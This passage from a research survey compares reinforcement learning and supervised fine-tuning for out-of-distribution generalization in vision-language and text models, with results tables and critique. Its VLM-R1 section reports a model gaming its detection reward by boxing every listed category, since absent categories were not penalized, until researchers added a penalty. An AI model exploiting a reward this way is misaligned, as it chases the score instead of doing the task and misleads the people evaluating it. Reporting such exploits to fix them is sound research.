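|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 65 trained | 6.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| 2B | 15 new, COCO | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
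| 2B | 13 rare, LVIS | 2.7 | 7.6 | 20.7 |
| 7B | 65 trained | 17.5 | 17.5 | 25.4 |
| 7B | 15 new, COCO | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| 7B | 13 rare, LVIS | 15.7 | 24.0 | 30.4 |

The gains from RL carried over fully to new categories. SFT hardly improved performance on the categories used in training, so these figures do not show a model that memorized its training data and then failed elsewhere. After SFT, the 7B model gained 8.3 points on the rare categories but none on the trained ones.

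RL probably made the model better at drawing boxes around things it could already recognize, rather than teaching it about new objects. The 2B model's score for sugar bowls rose from 0 to 40.2 under RL, although its training categories did not include them, so it must have learned from pretraining what a sugar bowl looks like. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that RL produces a "true deep understanding of the task". The original 2B model scored 2.4 on futons, so it did recognize a few, although Liu and colleagues list futons and egg rolls among the categories that the original or SFT models could not recognize at all.

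When Liu and colleagues redid the COCO test for the follow-up, RL's lead shrank. They trained on ten images from each of 48 categories and tested on 17 new categories. The 2B model scored 27.9 with RL and 16.7 with SFT, a lead of 11.2 points, compared with 17.7 in the first version. For the 7B model, the lead fell from 10.1 points to 5.4. The choice of categories and training images therefore considerably affects the size of RL's lead, though not its direction.

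The follow-up also tests models on pets after training them on two images of each kind of flower. As training went on, the SFT model improved on flowers, but its accuracy on pets dropped far below that of the original model. The RL model kept its ability to tell pets apart. This is the clearest case of harm from SFT in the two papers, because the SFT model did learn its training task. It may have forgotten what the breeds look like, or started answering with the names of flowers, much as Chu and colleagues' navigation model kept giving compass directions.

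### A detection reward that the model exploited

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for detection on a dataset that describes objects in full sentences. Each prompt listed some objects that were in the picture and some that were not. They first used mAP itself as the reward, and the model learned to exploit it.

The standard scoring program for COCO ignores any category that does not occur in the picture. If the prompt mentions a horse and the picture has none, boxes labelled "horse" cost nothing. The model could raise its expected reward by drawing boxes for everything on the list, and its answers became extremely long and repetitive. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for excess boxes:

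$$R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

When an image has three ground-truth objects and the model predicts twelve boxes, the penalty cuts the reward to a quarter of its value. Under the new reward, the model began to reason in writing about which objects were present before predicting any boxes.

The next table compares the arms on COCO and OVDEval, a detection benchmark that includes celebrities, landmarks, positions and relationships between objects. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects the model found.

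| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 53.15 | 39.40 | 26.50 |
| RL with the penalty | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |
| RL with plain mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| RL with the penalty, trained on COCO | 12.6 | 48.43 | 31.86 | 24.48 |

(The running text of the paper puts RL's precision at 57.57, not 67.34, so the size of that gain is uncertain.)

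RL produced both the best and the worst results. With the plain reward, the RL model scored below both the SFT model and the original model. More surprisingly, when RL used the improved reward but trained on COCO (last row), it lowered accuracy even on COCO. Shen and colleagues suspect that one-word labels such as "car" are too simple to encourage reasoning. That may be right, but Liu and colleagues got large gains from RL on the same kind of labels, with an older model and a different reward.

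RL with the penalty scored higher than SFT in six of the eight OVDEval categories. Shen and colleagues single out position, where RL led by 9.2 points, but both methods lowered the original model's score there, from 47.9 to 42.9 with RL and 33.7 with SFT. On relationships between objects, RL raised the score from 13.1 to 21.5, while SFT left it at 13.1.

SFT also transferred well to some categories. It raised the score for celebrities from 13.2 to 50.4, close to RL's 55.0, and did slightly better than RL on logos and landmarks. The model would not have improved like this if SFT had only fitted it to the phrases in its training set.

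### Harder phrases

The same team tested transfer to harder language. They trained on RefCOCO and two related collections, whose phrases describe an object by its appearance or position, such as its colour or whether it is on the left. The harder test was LISA-Grounding, whose phrases require inference. In one example, the model has to work out which player is the goalkeeper before it can draw the box. The table gives accuracy in percent by training step.

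| Step | RefCOCO, SFT | RefCOCO, RL | LISA, SFT | LISA, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.70 | 88.70 | 56.51 | 56.51 |
| 100 | 88.70 | 88.70 | 55.91 | 61.82 |
| 200 | 88.85 | 88.70 | 56.51 | 61.27 |
| 300 | 88.70 | 89.40 | 55.66 | 61.64 |
| 400 | 88.25 | 89.25 | 55.18 | 62.60 |
| 500 | 88.85 | 90.00 | 55.66 | 61.88 |
| 600 | 88.70 | 90.55 | 54.82 | 63.14 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that these results support the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". RL's final lead of 8.3 points on LISA is substantial, but SFT's 1.7-point decline could easily be chance, because with 1,000 test phrases the standard error of one accuracy would be about 1.6 points. SFT barely changed the model and did not improve accuracy on RefCOCO, so there is no sign that it memorized the training task.

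About four fifths of RL's improvement on LISA came in the first 100 steps, before accuracy on RefCOCO had moved at all. If the model had first become better at ordinary phrases and then applied that skill to harder ones, RefCOCO should have improved first or at the same time. The early gain probably has another cause, which may be the written reasoning that the RL prompt asks for. Working out who the goalkeeper is takes an inference, which writing may help with, while finding the cup on the left does not. Testing the original model with the same reasoning prompt would show how much of the early gain came from the written reasoning and how much from training. Lu and colleagues, who also tested on LISA, attribute RL's advantage to the difficulty of the training examples instead.

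Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLLaVA*, ran a similar experiment to demonstrate their training software. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same three collections of ordinary phrases. Average IoU on LISA rose 11.1 points, from 20.78 to 31.88. The gains on the three training collections were 12.4, 9.0 and 4.7 points, so the improvement carried over almost fully to harder phrases. They conclude that RL improves understanding instead of encouraging memorization. But they did not train an SFT model for comparison, and SFT on the same data might have produced some or all of the gain. The experiment is therefore evidence that skills transfer after RL, but not that they transfer better than after SFT.

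The gain is about the same as the 10.7 points Liu and colleagues got by training the same model on LISA's own images. The comparison is rough because their original model started at 26.9 rather than 20.78. Still, it suggests that practice with indirect phrases was not essential and much of the gain came from learning to draw better boxes.

### How closely the two arms matched

In the comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning used the same images and annotations. Other conditions varied between tests, as did the definition of "out-of-distribution".

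| Comparison | Training length | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, few images of COCO and LVIS | 200 steps in both arms | Images only |
| Liu and colleagues, LISA | 500 steps in both arms | Images only |
| Liu and colleagues, open vocabulary | Not stated | Categories |
| Shen and colleagues, detection | 2 passes through the data | Categories and kinds of description |
| Shen and colleagues, phrases | Same steps and learning rate | Harder phrases |
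| Zhao and colleagues, phrases | 300 steps, no SFT arm | Harder phrases |

LISA thus counts as in-distribution for Liu and colleagues, who trained on it, and as out-of-distribution for the others.

Shen and colleagues trained both methods for the same number of steps, but RL used more computation per step. For each prompt, the model learned from eight sampled answers under RL and from one reference answer under SFT. Chu and colleagues had instead equalized computation. Using the same learning rate could also make the comparison unfair, since the two methods may work best at different rates. In the phrase experiment, RL improved at a learning rate that left SFT's performance almost unchanged.

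It is also unclear whether the SFT and RL runs updated the same parts of the model. The SFT instructions in Om AI Lab's *VLM-R1* code repository use a full fine-tuning configuration, while the team's RL software also offers LoRA and a frozen vision encoder.

In every comparison, the RL models had to reason in writing before they answered and were rewarded for doing so. The SFT models imitated the datasets' boxes and labels, which come without reasoning. These experiments therefore compare RL with reasoning to SFT without it, so any benefit of the reasoning counts in RL's favour.

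Small errors in the SFT setup can also affect the comparison. When Om AI Lab first announced VLM-R1, it reported that RL generalized better than SFT on RefGTA, a test with pictures from a video game. A later note on the model's page explains that the SFT runs had used a mismatched pixel setting. This can hurt accuracy when the answers are pixel coordinates, because a box that fits an object at one image size misses it at another. The team corrected the setting and reran the comparison on LISA-Grounding, the harder test on which RL finished 8.3 points ahead.

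## Does RL transfer better in counting, spatial reasoning and chart reading?

A count is either right or wrong, so RL gets none of the partial credit that may have helped it with boxes. In early February, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *R1-V* that RL still transferred well. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and tested it on pictures from Super-CLEVR, where the objects are vehicles such as cars, aeroplanes and motorbikes. After 100 training steps, which took half an hour on eight GPUs and cost $2.62, accuracy on the vehicles had risen from 48.0% to 82.5%.

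A later copy of the project page on ecosyste.ms lists the test as "SuperClevr-200", and both scores are consistent with 200 questions. With that many questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so a gain of 34.5 points is too large to be chance. Under the published settings, 100 steps cover only about 1,600 of the roughly 70,000 training pictures, so the model could probably already count fairly well, and RL made it do so more reliably.

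On the R1-V project page, Chen and colleagues claim that RL beats SFT trained on written reasoning, but the scores listed beside the evaluation script cover only the original model and the RL model. They added SFT code nine days after the release. In a later post, they say that SFT sometimes did better on familiar cases and RL did better on new ones. They rewarded the model for putting its answer between the right tags, so the gain between the two scores could come from better counting, better formatting or both. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, since *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) lists R1-V among the projects in which replies became shorter during RL.

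### Three tasks and four kinds of training

*Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made a much fuller comparison, with three tasks, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and two kinds of SFT. The figures below come from the March 2025 version. The paper appeared at NeurIPS later that year.

| Task | Training examples | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 35,000 from CLEVR-Math | 1,000 from CLEVR-Math | 1,000 with Super-CLEVR vehicles |
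| Geometry | 4,500 from GeoMath | 820 from GeoMath | 800 from Geometry3K |
| Spatial transformation | 60,000 from TRANCE | 6,000 seen from the front | The same 6,000 seen from the left and from the right |

The counting questions also require some arithmetic, such as working out how many objects are left after all the spheres are removed. In the geometry task, which the paper calls structure perception, the model has to find angles, lengths and areas in diagrams. In spatial transformation, the model gets pictures of a scene before and after a change and has to list the one to four steps between them, such as turning one object red or moving another to the left. Both pictures show the scene from the front during training, but in the OOD test the second picture shows it from one side. Of the three tasks, this one has the most purely visual shift.

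Answer-only SFT trains on final answers. Chain-of-thought (CoT) SFT trains on reasoning written out before the answer, often by a stronger model such as GPT-4o. The third method applies GRPO directly to the released model. The fourth starts with a short round of CoT SFT on 1,600 examples, called a warm start, and then applies GRPO. All scores are percentages, and the last column averages the left and right views.

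| Model | Training | Counting ID | Counting OOD | Geometry ID | Geometry OOD | Spatial ID | Spatial OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 82.4 | 32.0 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 2B | Answer-only SFT | 96.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 | 22.5 | 77.4 | 49.8 |
| 2B | CoT SFT | 85.5 | 46.5 | 43.1 | 25.3 | 64.4 | 43.0 |
| 2B | RL alone | 98.4 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| 2B | Warm start, then RL | 96.8 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 33.1 | 74.6 | 64.1 |
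| 7B | None | 98.6 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| 7B | Answer-only SFT | 95.0 | 33.9 | 51.3 | 25.4 | 82.2 | 54.6 |
| 7B | CoT SFT | 87.3 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 47.9 |
| 7B | RL alone | 99.4 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| 7B | Warm start, then RL | 95.6 | 51.0 | 59.3 | 49.3 | 80.0 | 59.0 |

(The paper's detailed tables differ slightly from this summary in places. For the 2B model on the vehicles, they give 39.6 for answer-only SFT and 52.1 for the warm start followed by RL.)

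A warm start followed by RL beat both kinds of SFT on every OOD test, at both model sizes. RL alone was less consistent. It beat answer-only SFT in five of the six OOD comparisons and CoT SFT in four, but with the 2B model it scored far below SFT on spatial transformation.

### New objects and new questions

The counting test mixes two kinds of distribution shift. Three quarters of the Super-CLEVR questions are of types that appear in the training data, and only the objects are new. The other 250 questions combine addition and subtraction, which no training question did.

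| Training | 2B, familiar types | 2B, new type | 7B, familiar types | 7B, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 0.0 | 54.5 | 4.8 |
| Answer-only SFT | 51.1 | 5.2 | 42.5 | 8.0 |
| CoT SFT | 49.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 | 33.6 |
| RL alone | 58.0 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 21.2 |
| Warm start, then RL | 60.0 | 28.4 | 56.1 | 35.6 |

RL alone transferred better to new objects than either kind of SFT. On the new type of question, however, CoT SFT beat RL alone by 31.6 points with the 2B model and by 12.4 with the 7B model. Both differences are well beyond the sampling noise expected with 250 questions. The claim that SFT memorizes therefore doesn't hold in the only part of this test that requires the model to combine skills in a new way.

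This is probably because the written examples show each operation as a separate step. A model that has learned to write "there are two cars, add seven" can add another step for a subtraction. RL can only reinforce a procedure that the model already produces sometimes, and the 2B model got none of these questions right before training. RL after the warm start may even have caused the model to lose some of the procedure. The 2B model's accuracy on the new questions fell from 39.2% after 200 steps of RL to 28.4% at the end, while its accuracy on familiar types rose.

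### A model that could already count

The 7B model answered 98.6% of the CLEVR-Math questions correctly before any training, so its accuracy had almost no room to improve. The next table shows the results of training it with answer-only SFT and with RL alone.

| Step | SFT, ID | SFT, OOD | SFT, gap | RL, ID | RL, OOD | RL, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.6 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
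| 100 | 68.4 | 37.7 | 30.7 | 97.7 | 57.0 | 40.7 |
| 600 | 74.0 | 27.1 | 46.9 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 45.8 |
| 1,200 | 87.9 | 32.4 | 55.5 | 99.2 | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| End | 95.0 | 33.9 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 53.0 | 46.4 |

During the first 100 steps of SFT, the model's accuracy fell by 30 points on the questions it was training on. It regained most of the loss over the remaining 2,087 steps but did not return to its starting accuracy. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is almost meaningless here, because it is smallest at step 100, when the model gets nearly a third of the ID questions wrong, and widens as the model recovers.

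This decline must have come from either reference answers that differed in form from what the model would have written or a learning rate that was too high. Learning the training task too well can't explain it. SFT barely changes answers that a model already finds likely, so training on correct answers should have left a model with 98.6% accuracy nearly unchanged. CoT SFT also lowered accuracy, to 80.0% at step 100 and 87.3% at the end.

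GRPO limits the harm in this situation because it hardly trains a model on questions it can already answer. If each answer has a 98.6% chance of being right, all eight answers in a group are right about 89% of the time, and the advantages are then zero if the format is also right. Even so, when Tan and colleagues trained the 2B model with RL alone, its accuracy on both tests dropped sharply and recovered within the first 100 steps, as the model switched from answering directly to writing out its reasoning.

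RL made all of its improvement on the vehicles by step 100, when accuracy on the familiar questions was slightly below its starting value. Better counting of CLEVR solids therefore can't explain the improvement. Shen and colleagues' results on harder phrases had the same pattern, and written reasoning is again a plausible explanation. It would also fit the accuracy of CoT SFT on the vehicles, which reached 57.2% at step 200, above RL's final score, before falling to 42.4%.

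### Multiple-choice geometry

On geometry, answer-only SFT did improve the 7B model on the training task, raising its accuracy on GeoMath from 43.3% to 51.3%, but its accuracy on Geometry3K fell from 43.9% to 25.4%. RL alone raised both. This result looks more like the contrast that Chu and colleagues described than any other in the paper.

Half of the Geometry3K questions are multiple-choice and half are open, and the two halves give a different picture of what went wrong.

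| Training | 2B, multiple-choice | 2B, open | 7B, multiple-choice | 7B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | 28.8 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| CoT SFT | 26.8 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| RL alone | 43.3 | 21.8 | 66.3 | 43.3 |
| Warm start, then RL | 36.8 | 29.5 | 59.0 | 39.5 |

(The row labels in the paper's detailed 7B table seem to have slipped by one line. The 7B figures here are the ones whose averages match the summary.)

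Guessing among four options gives 25%, so both SFT models were close to guessing on the multiple-choice half. After CoT SFT, the 7B model did better on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, although a model that can work out an angle should also be able to find it in a list. Its ability to choose an option in the Geometry3K format seems to have suffered more than its ability to do geometry. It still scored 61.7% on GeoMath's multiple-choice questions.

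Nearly all of RL's lead over CoT SFT comes from the multiple-choice half. With the 7B model, RL alone led by 37 points on multiple-choice questions and 6.5 on open ones. With the 2B model, RL led by 16.5 points on multiple-choice questions but trailed CoT SFT by 2 points on open ones. RL's advantage is useful when a model must answer questions in an unfamiliar format, but it is weaker evidence about the transfer of geometric reasoning than the averages suggest.

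The choice of warm-start demonstrations also affected accuracy after GRPO. When Tan and colleagues replaced the 7B model's geometry demonstrations with a mixture that included visual puzzles and graphs, its final accuracy on Geometry3K fell from 49.3% to 40.3%, below the untrained model's.

### New viewpoints

Spatial transformation was the hardest task before fine-tuning. The released 2B model scored 3.8%, so RL alone rarely had a good answer to reinforce, and it reached only 42.1% in distribution. Chu and colleagues saw a more severe version of this problem in the card game, where RL failed to improve Llama-3.2 without SFT first. SFT supplies correct answers from the first step, and answer-only SFT raised the 2B model's score to 77.4%.

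The warm start solved the problem. The 2B model then scored 74.6% from the front, slightly below answer-only SFT, and 64.1% from the sides, 14.3 points above it. This is the study's best evidence for RL, because both models learned the task about equally well and only the viewpoint changed. With the 7B model, the side-view lead was only 4.4 points. The warm-started model was also trained on 1,600 examples of written reasoning that the answer-only model never received. These examples alone don't explain the lead, because CoT SFT without RL did worse than answer-only SFT from every viewpoint.

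How well RL transferred depended heavily on the reward. Each step in the model's list names a function, an object and a value, for example "change the colour of object 2 to red". The accuracy reward is

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{n_{\text{full}} + \alpha\, n_{\text{part}} + \beta\, n_{\text{func}}}{\max(\text{steps written},\ \text{steps required})}$$

where $n_{\text{full}}$ counts fully correct steps, $n_{\text{part}}$ those with the right function and either the right object or the right value, and $n_{\text{func}}$ those with only the right function. Suppose the solution has two steps, and the model gets one fully right and gives the wrong colour in the other. With $\alpha = \beta = 0$, the standard setting, the reward is 1/2 = 0.5. If near misses earn credit ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$), it is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If they cost something ($\alpha = -0.25$, $\beta = -0.5$), it is 0.75/2 ≈ 0.38.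 Tan and colleagues trained both sizes with all three settings, each time after the warm start.

| Near misses | 2B, ID | 2B, OOD | 7B, ID | 7B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 74.6 | 64.1 | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| Rewarded | 79.2 | 55.9 | 80.9 | 52.9 |
| Penalized | 73.7 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 64.0 |

Partial credit for near misses raised accuracy in distribution but lowered it out of distribution (OOD). With that reward, the 7B model transferred slightly worse than answer-only SFT, which scored 54.6% on side views. Changing the reward shifted OOD accuracy by 11 points, more than twice RL's lead over SFT at this size. Tan and colleagues suggest that soft rewards limit adaptability, but this mostly restates the result. Partial credit doesn't always help transfer, even if it works well for bounding boxes.

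### Rooms on video

One weakness of the object-location comparisons was that the RL models wrote out their reasoning and the SFT models didn't. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, where they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far the table is from the door. They tried GRPO with two prompts that ask for reasoning or observation first and one that asks only for a short answer. The short-answer prompt worked best, so their main RL model and their SFT model both answer directly.

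The researchers built more than 100,000 training questions from 3D scans of rooms, covering six of the eight question types in the VSI-Bench benchmark. They left out the other two, planning a route and recalling the order in which objects appear, partly because the scans don't supply the answers and partly to test transfer. The figures are averages over question types.

| Model | Question types | Before training | SFT | RL |
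|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6 trained | 23.8 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| 2B | 2 held out | 21.8 | 23.7 | 22.9 |
| 7B | 6 trained | 32.8 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| 7B | 2 held out | 30.2 | 33.2 | 32.8 |

RL was clearly better than SFT on the question types in the training data but no better on the others, which is the reverse of what the slogan predicts. SFT also improved slightly on the held-out types, mainly on route planning, where the 7B model's score rose from 27.8 to 33.0 with SFT and to 34.0 with RL. Liao and colleagues point out that a route consists of changes of direction, which were part of the training. Neither method helped much with order of appearance.

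Most of RL's lead with the 2B model came from questions with numerical answers. Counting rose from 21.4 to 53.6 with RL and to 29.6 with SFT. On the two trained question types about relative distance and direction, RL led by only 1.2 and 2.6 points. The RL reward for a numerical answer depends on how far it is from the true value, so RL gave credit for close answers and SFT didn't, as with boxes. The held-out types are multiple choice, where being close doesn't help.

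The prompt made a large difference to RL. With the short-answer prompt, the 2B model averaged 35.4 over all eight types. When it had to think step by step during training and testing, it averaged 29.6, the same as after SFT. Writing out the reasoning lowered this model's score on these questions, which makes it hard to credit reasoning with RL's advantage in general. Training also collapsed without the KL penalty, even though the penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001.

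### Charts

Bad demonstrations are a problem in chart reading too. In *BigCharts-R1*, Masry, Puri and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, first by SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, Gemini Flash 2.0, and then with GRPO. They argue that SFT passes the teacher's mistakes on to the student and that RL can correct them, because the reward compares the student's answer with the true one.

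To limit these mistakes, the researchers have the teacher, Gemini, write code that imitates each chart instead of reading values off the original. They then run the code and train on the new picture, whose underlying numbers they know exactly. They started with 245,414 charts and kept 134,950, with about 1.8 million questions. The written reasoning is short, with a median of 39 tokens.

For an answer $\hat y$ when the true value is $y$, the reward for numbers is

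$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |\hat y - y| / |y|}$$

If a bar stands at 50, an answer of 45 earns about 0.91 and an answer of 100 earns 0.5. An answer of 0 also earns 0.5, whatever the chart contains. GRPO limits this flaw by comparing answers to the same question, so 0 scores lower than any answer with a smaller relative error. It could still score highest if all the other answers were more than twice the true value. Text answers earn 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

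Masry and colleagues report that their models generalize better to out-of-distribution charts, but we can't tell from the two-stage training how much of the improvement is due to RL itself. The SFT stage uses synthetic questions and the teacher's reasoning, while the RL stage uses human-labelled questions, so data quality changes along with the method. More SFT on the human-labelled questions would be the natural control.

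The charts that Gemini imitated include some from PlotQA, DVQA and FigureQA, three older collections of synthetic charts, so a model trained on the full dataset has seen close relatives of the charts in those collections. Evidence of out-of-distribution transfer to them has to come from models trained on other charts, for instance on ChartQA alone.

### Differences by task and type of shift

The table below gives RL's lead in OOD accuracy in percentage points, rounded to whole points. A minus sign means that SFT did better.

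| Task | Type of shift | SFT arm | RL arm | 2B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | New objects, familiar questions | Answer-only | RL alone | +7 | +21 |
| Counting | New objects, new type of question | Answer-only | RL alone | 0 | +13 |
| Counting | New objects, new type of question | CoT | RL alone | −32 | −12 |
| Geometry, multiple-choice | New collection | CoT | RL alone | +17 | +37 |
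| Geometry, open | New collection | CoT | RL alone | −2 | +7 |
| Spatial transformation | New viewpoint | Answer-only | RL alone | −16 | +2 |
| Spatial transformation | New viewpoint | Answer-only | Warm start, then RL | +14 | +4 |
| Rooms on video | New types of question | Answer-only | RL with short answers | −1 | 0 |

The first seven rows come from Tan and colleagues and the last from Liao and colleagues. RL's largest leads over SFT were on familiar kinds of question with new pictures or a new answer format. On new kinds of question, its results were mixed. In counting, RL alone beat answer-only SFT with the 7B model but not with the 2B model, and at both sizes it scored well below SFT trained on written reasoning. On video, RL and SFT performed about equally.

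## How much of the gap comes from the prompts and answers used in supervised training?

In Tan and colleagues' counting test with a 7B model, SFT on bare answers led to worse performance than RL on new kinds of question, while SFT on written reasoning led to better performance than RL. Only the reference answers differed between the two SFT runs. The card game raises the same issue, because Chu and colleagues trained their SFT model on one kind of answer under one rule.

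### What each method had to learn from

In the card game of Chu and colleagues, each method gave the model information that the other did not.

| | Further SFT | Further RL |
|---|---|---|
| Value of jack, queen and king | Always 10 | Always 10 |
| Correct formulas supplied | One per hand | None |
| Wrong answers | None | The model's own, each with a penalty |
| Verifier messages | None | After each failed attempt |
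| Reasoning before the formula | Only a list of cards and values | Only a list of cards and values |

SFT showed the model a solved hand, while PPO made it find the solution by trial. But PPO also gave the model evidence about what not to write, and practice in the revision format used in the test.

Both models were trained on only one rule. PPO even penalized the model for counting a king as 13, since that was wrong under the training rule. Training on a single rule therefore cannot fully explain why accuracy under the new rule rose with RL and fell with SFT, though it may explain the drop with SFT.

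### SFT on failed attempts

To address the possible objection that their SFT data was too clean, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on the text-based card task with earlier errors and verifier messages in the prompts. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data".

That conclusion is too broad because the experiment varied the attempts in the prompts while keeping the same rule. The king still equals 10 in both a prompt with two failed formulas and the expert answer that follows. The training text is more varied, but the model can still count every king as 10 without making an error.

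SFT on prompts that contain an error also differs from penalizing the error with PPO, because SFT raises the probability of the expert's answer after the error, while PPO lowers the probability of the error itself. The answers still contained no search for a formula, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on written reasoning would have transferred. The experiment also had no image version.

Later work on text models suggests that mistakes can be useful in SFT when they come with reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding reasoning that ends in a wrong answer to the SFT data gave better out-of-domain accuracy than using correct examples alone. Their method for using such unfiltered data raised out-of-domain performance by 5.51% with Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the gain to valid intermediate steps in the failed solutions. A failed attempt in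 the card game is just a wrong formula, so it contains few such steps.

### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' 800,000 demonstrations and gave each model one attempt per hand. They also trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

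During the usual answer-only SFT, accuracy under changed instructions typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured how often responses were valid, meaning that they followed the new instructions, whether or not they solved the task. In the card game, a valid response had to use the new card values in a legal formula. The share of valid responses was high early in SFT and then dropped quickly, except for Qwen on the card game, where it stayed moderate.

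They proposed that a frozen prompt caused the gap. In SFT, the cards change from one example to the next, but the sentence about face cards stays the same. Because that sentence doesn't help the model predict the answer, training doesn't teach the model to use it.

The training loss penalizes ignoring the rule only when the rule varies across prompts. If the king always counts as 10, a model that has learned to write 10 for every king incurs no extra loss by ignoring the rule. If the prompts instead set the king to 8, 9 or 10 equally often, a model that ignores the rule can do no better than give each value a probability of one third, which produces a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ at that token. The model can remove this loss only by reading the rule.

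Low accuracy under a new rule doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a model that has become worse at arithmetic would also score low. Lin and colleagues separated the two explanations with "fake" environments, in which the prompt states a new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. When the hand is a king, a four, a two and a five, and the prompt sets the king to 5, a model that follows the prompt can answer (5 + 5) × 2 + 4 = 24, but the fake environment marks this wrong. It accepts 10 + 4 + 2 × 5, which counts the king as 10. A high score in the fake environment therefore means that the model can still do the arithmetic but follows the old rule.

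After answer-only SFT, Llama solved 71% of ordinary hands, 68% in the fake environment and none when the face cards really counted as 5. It could still play almost as well as before, but it kept applying the training rule. This is much better evidence of a memorized rule than the drop in accuracy that Chu and colleagues reported. The Sokoban results are consistent with this. Qwen scored 93% in the fake environment and 98% in the ordinary one, and Llama scored 90% and 92%.

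Qwen behaved differently on cards. It solved 61% of ordinary hands but only 1% in the fake environment, so it was not using the old values. It still solved only 23% of hands in which face cards counted as 5, a failure that Lin and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't explain. Qwen may have read the new values and then failed to find a formula, which would fit its moderate validity.

### Varied rules and written reasoning

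Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the SFT data and kept the ordinary SFT loss. The first was to vary the rule. For instance, some card prompts set all three face cards to 8 or all three to 9, and others set them to 7, 8 and 9. In Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words in each example and defined those words in the prompt.

The second change was to use CoT demonstrations. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL. They then sampled 16 responses from it for every prompt and kept the correct ones, including their reasoning.

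For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama with GRPO. Neither could earn positive rewards from a cold start, so they first gave each model ten steps of SFT on the CoT demonstrations (about 1,280 examples at the listed batch size of 128). The RL models therefore also wrote out their reasoning, but trained under only one rule. The figures below are the percentages of hands Qwen solved.

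| Training | Face cards at 10 (ID) | All at 5 | All at 7 | All at 12 | 11, 12 and 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer-only SFT, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| CoT SFT | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| CoT SFT, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
| Warm start, then RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

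(Lin and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.)

Varying the rules raised accuracy when face cards counted as 5 from 23% to 71%. With Llama, the same change raised it from 0% to 64%, and the score in the fake environment fell from 68% to 0%. Llama had stopped using the old card values and started using the ones in the prompt.

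Accuracy under the training rule also rose, by 17 points with Qwen and 11 with Llama. Each extra rule turns the same hand into a new problem. If the king counts as 8, a solution to the example hand is 4 × 5 + 8/2 = 24, and if it counts as 9, a solution is (9 − 5) × (4 + 2) = 24. Training on varied rules may therefore have improved the models' arithmetic as well as made them read more carefully. This could be why it helped Qwen even though Qwen was not stuck on the old values.

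This remedy arguably makes the test easier by making it less out-of-distribution. A model trained on several values for the king has practised the kind of change that the test introduces, even if the value 5 is new. This objection is reasonable if the question is what a model can learn from a single rule, but it matters less to someone preparing training data, because a program can vary the rules with almost no effort.

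### Two shifts in one test

Training on varied rules raised Qwen's accuracy only from 6% to 7% on the test that Chu and colleagues used, where the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. When the face cards counted as 5, accuracy rose from 23% to 71%.

The difference comes from the numbers the model must calculate with. If a king counts as 5, a hand of a king, a four, a two and a five requires the same arithmetic as a hand of two fives, a four and a two, which can come up in training. The model only has to apply the new rule to the king. If the king counts as 12 or 13, the model must also calculate with a number that never appeared in the training hands.

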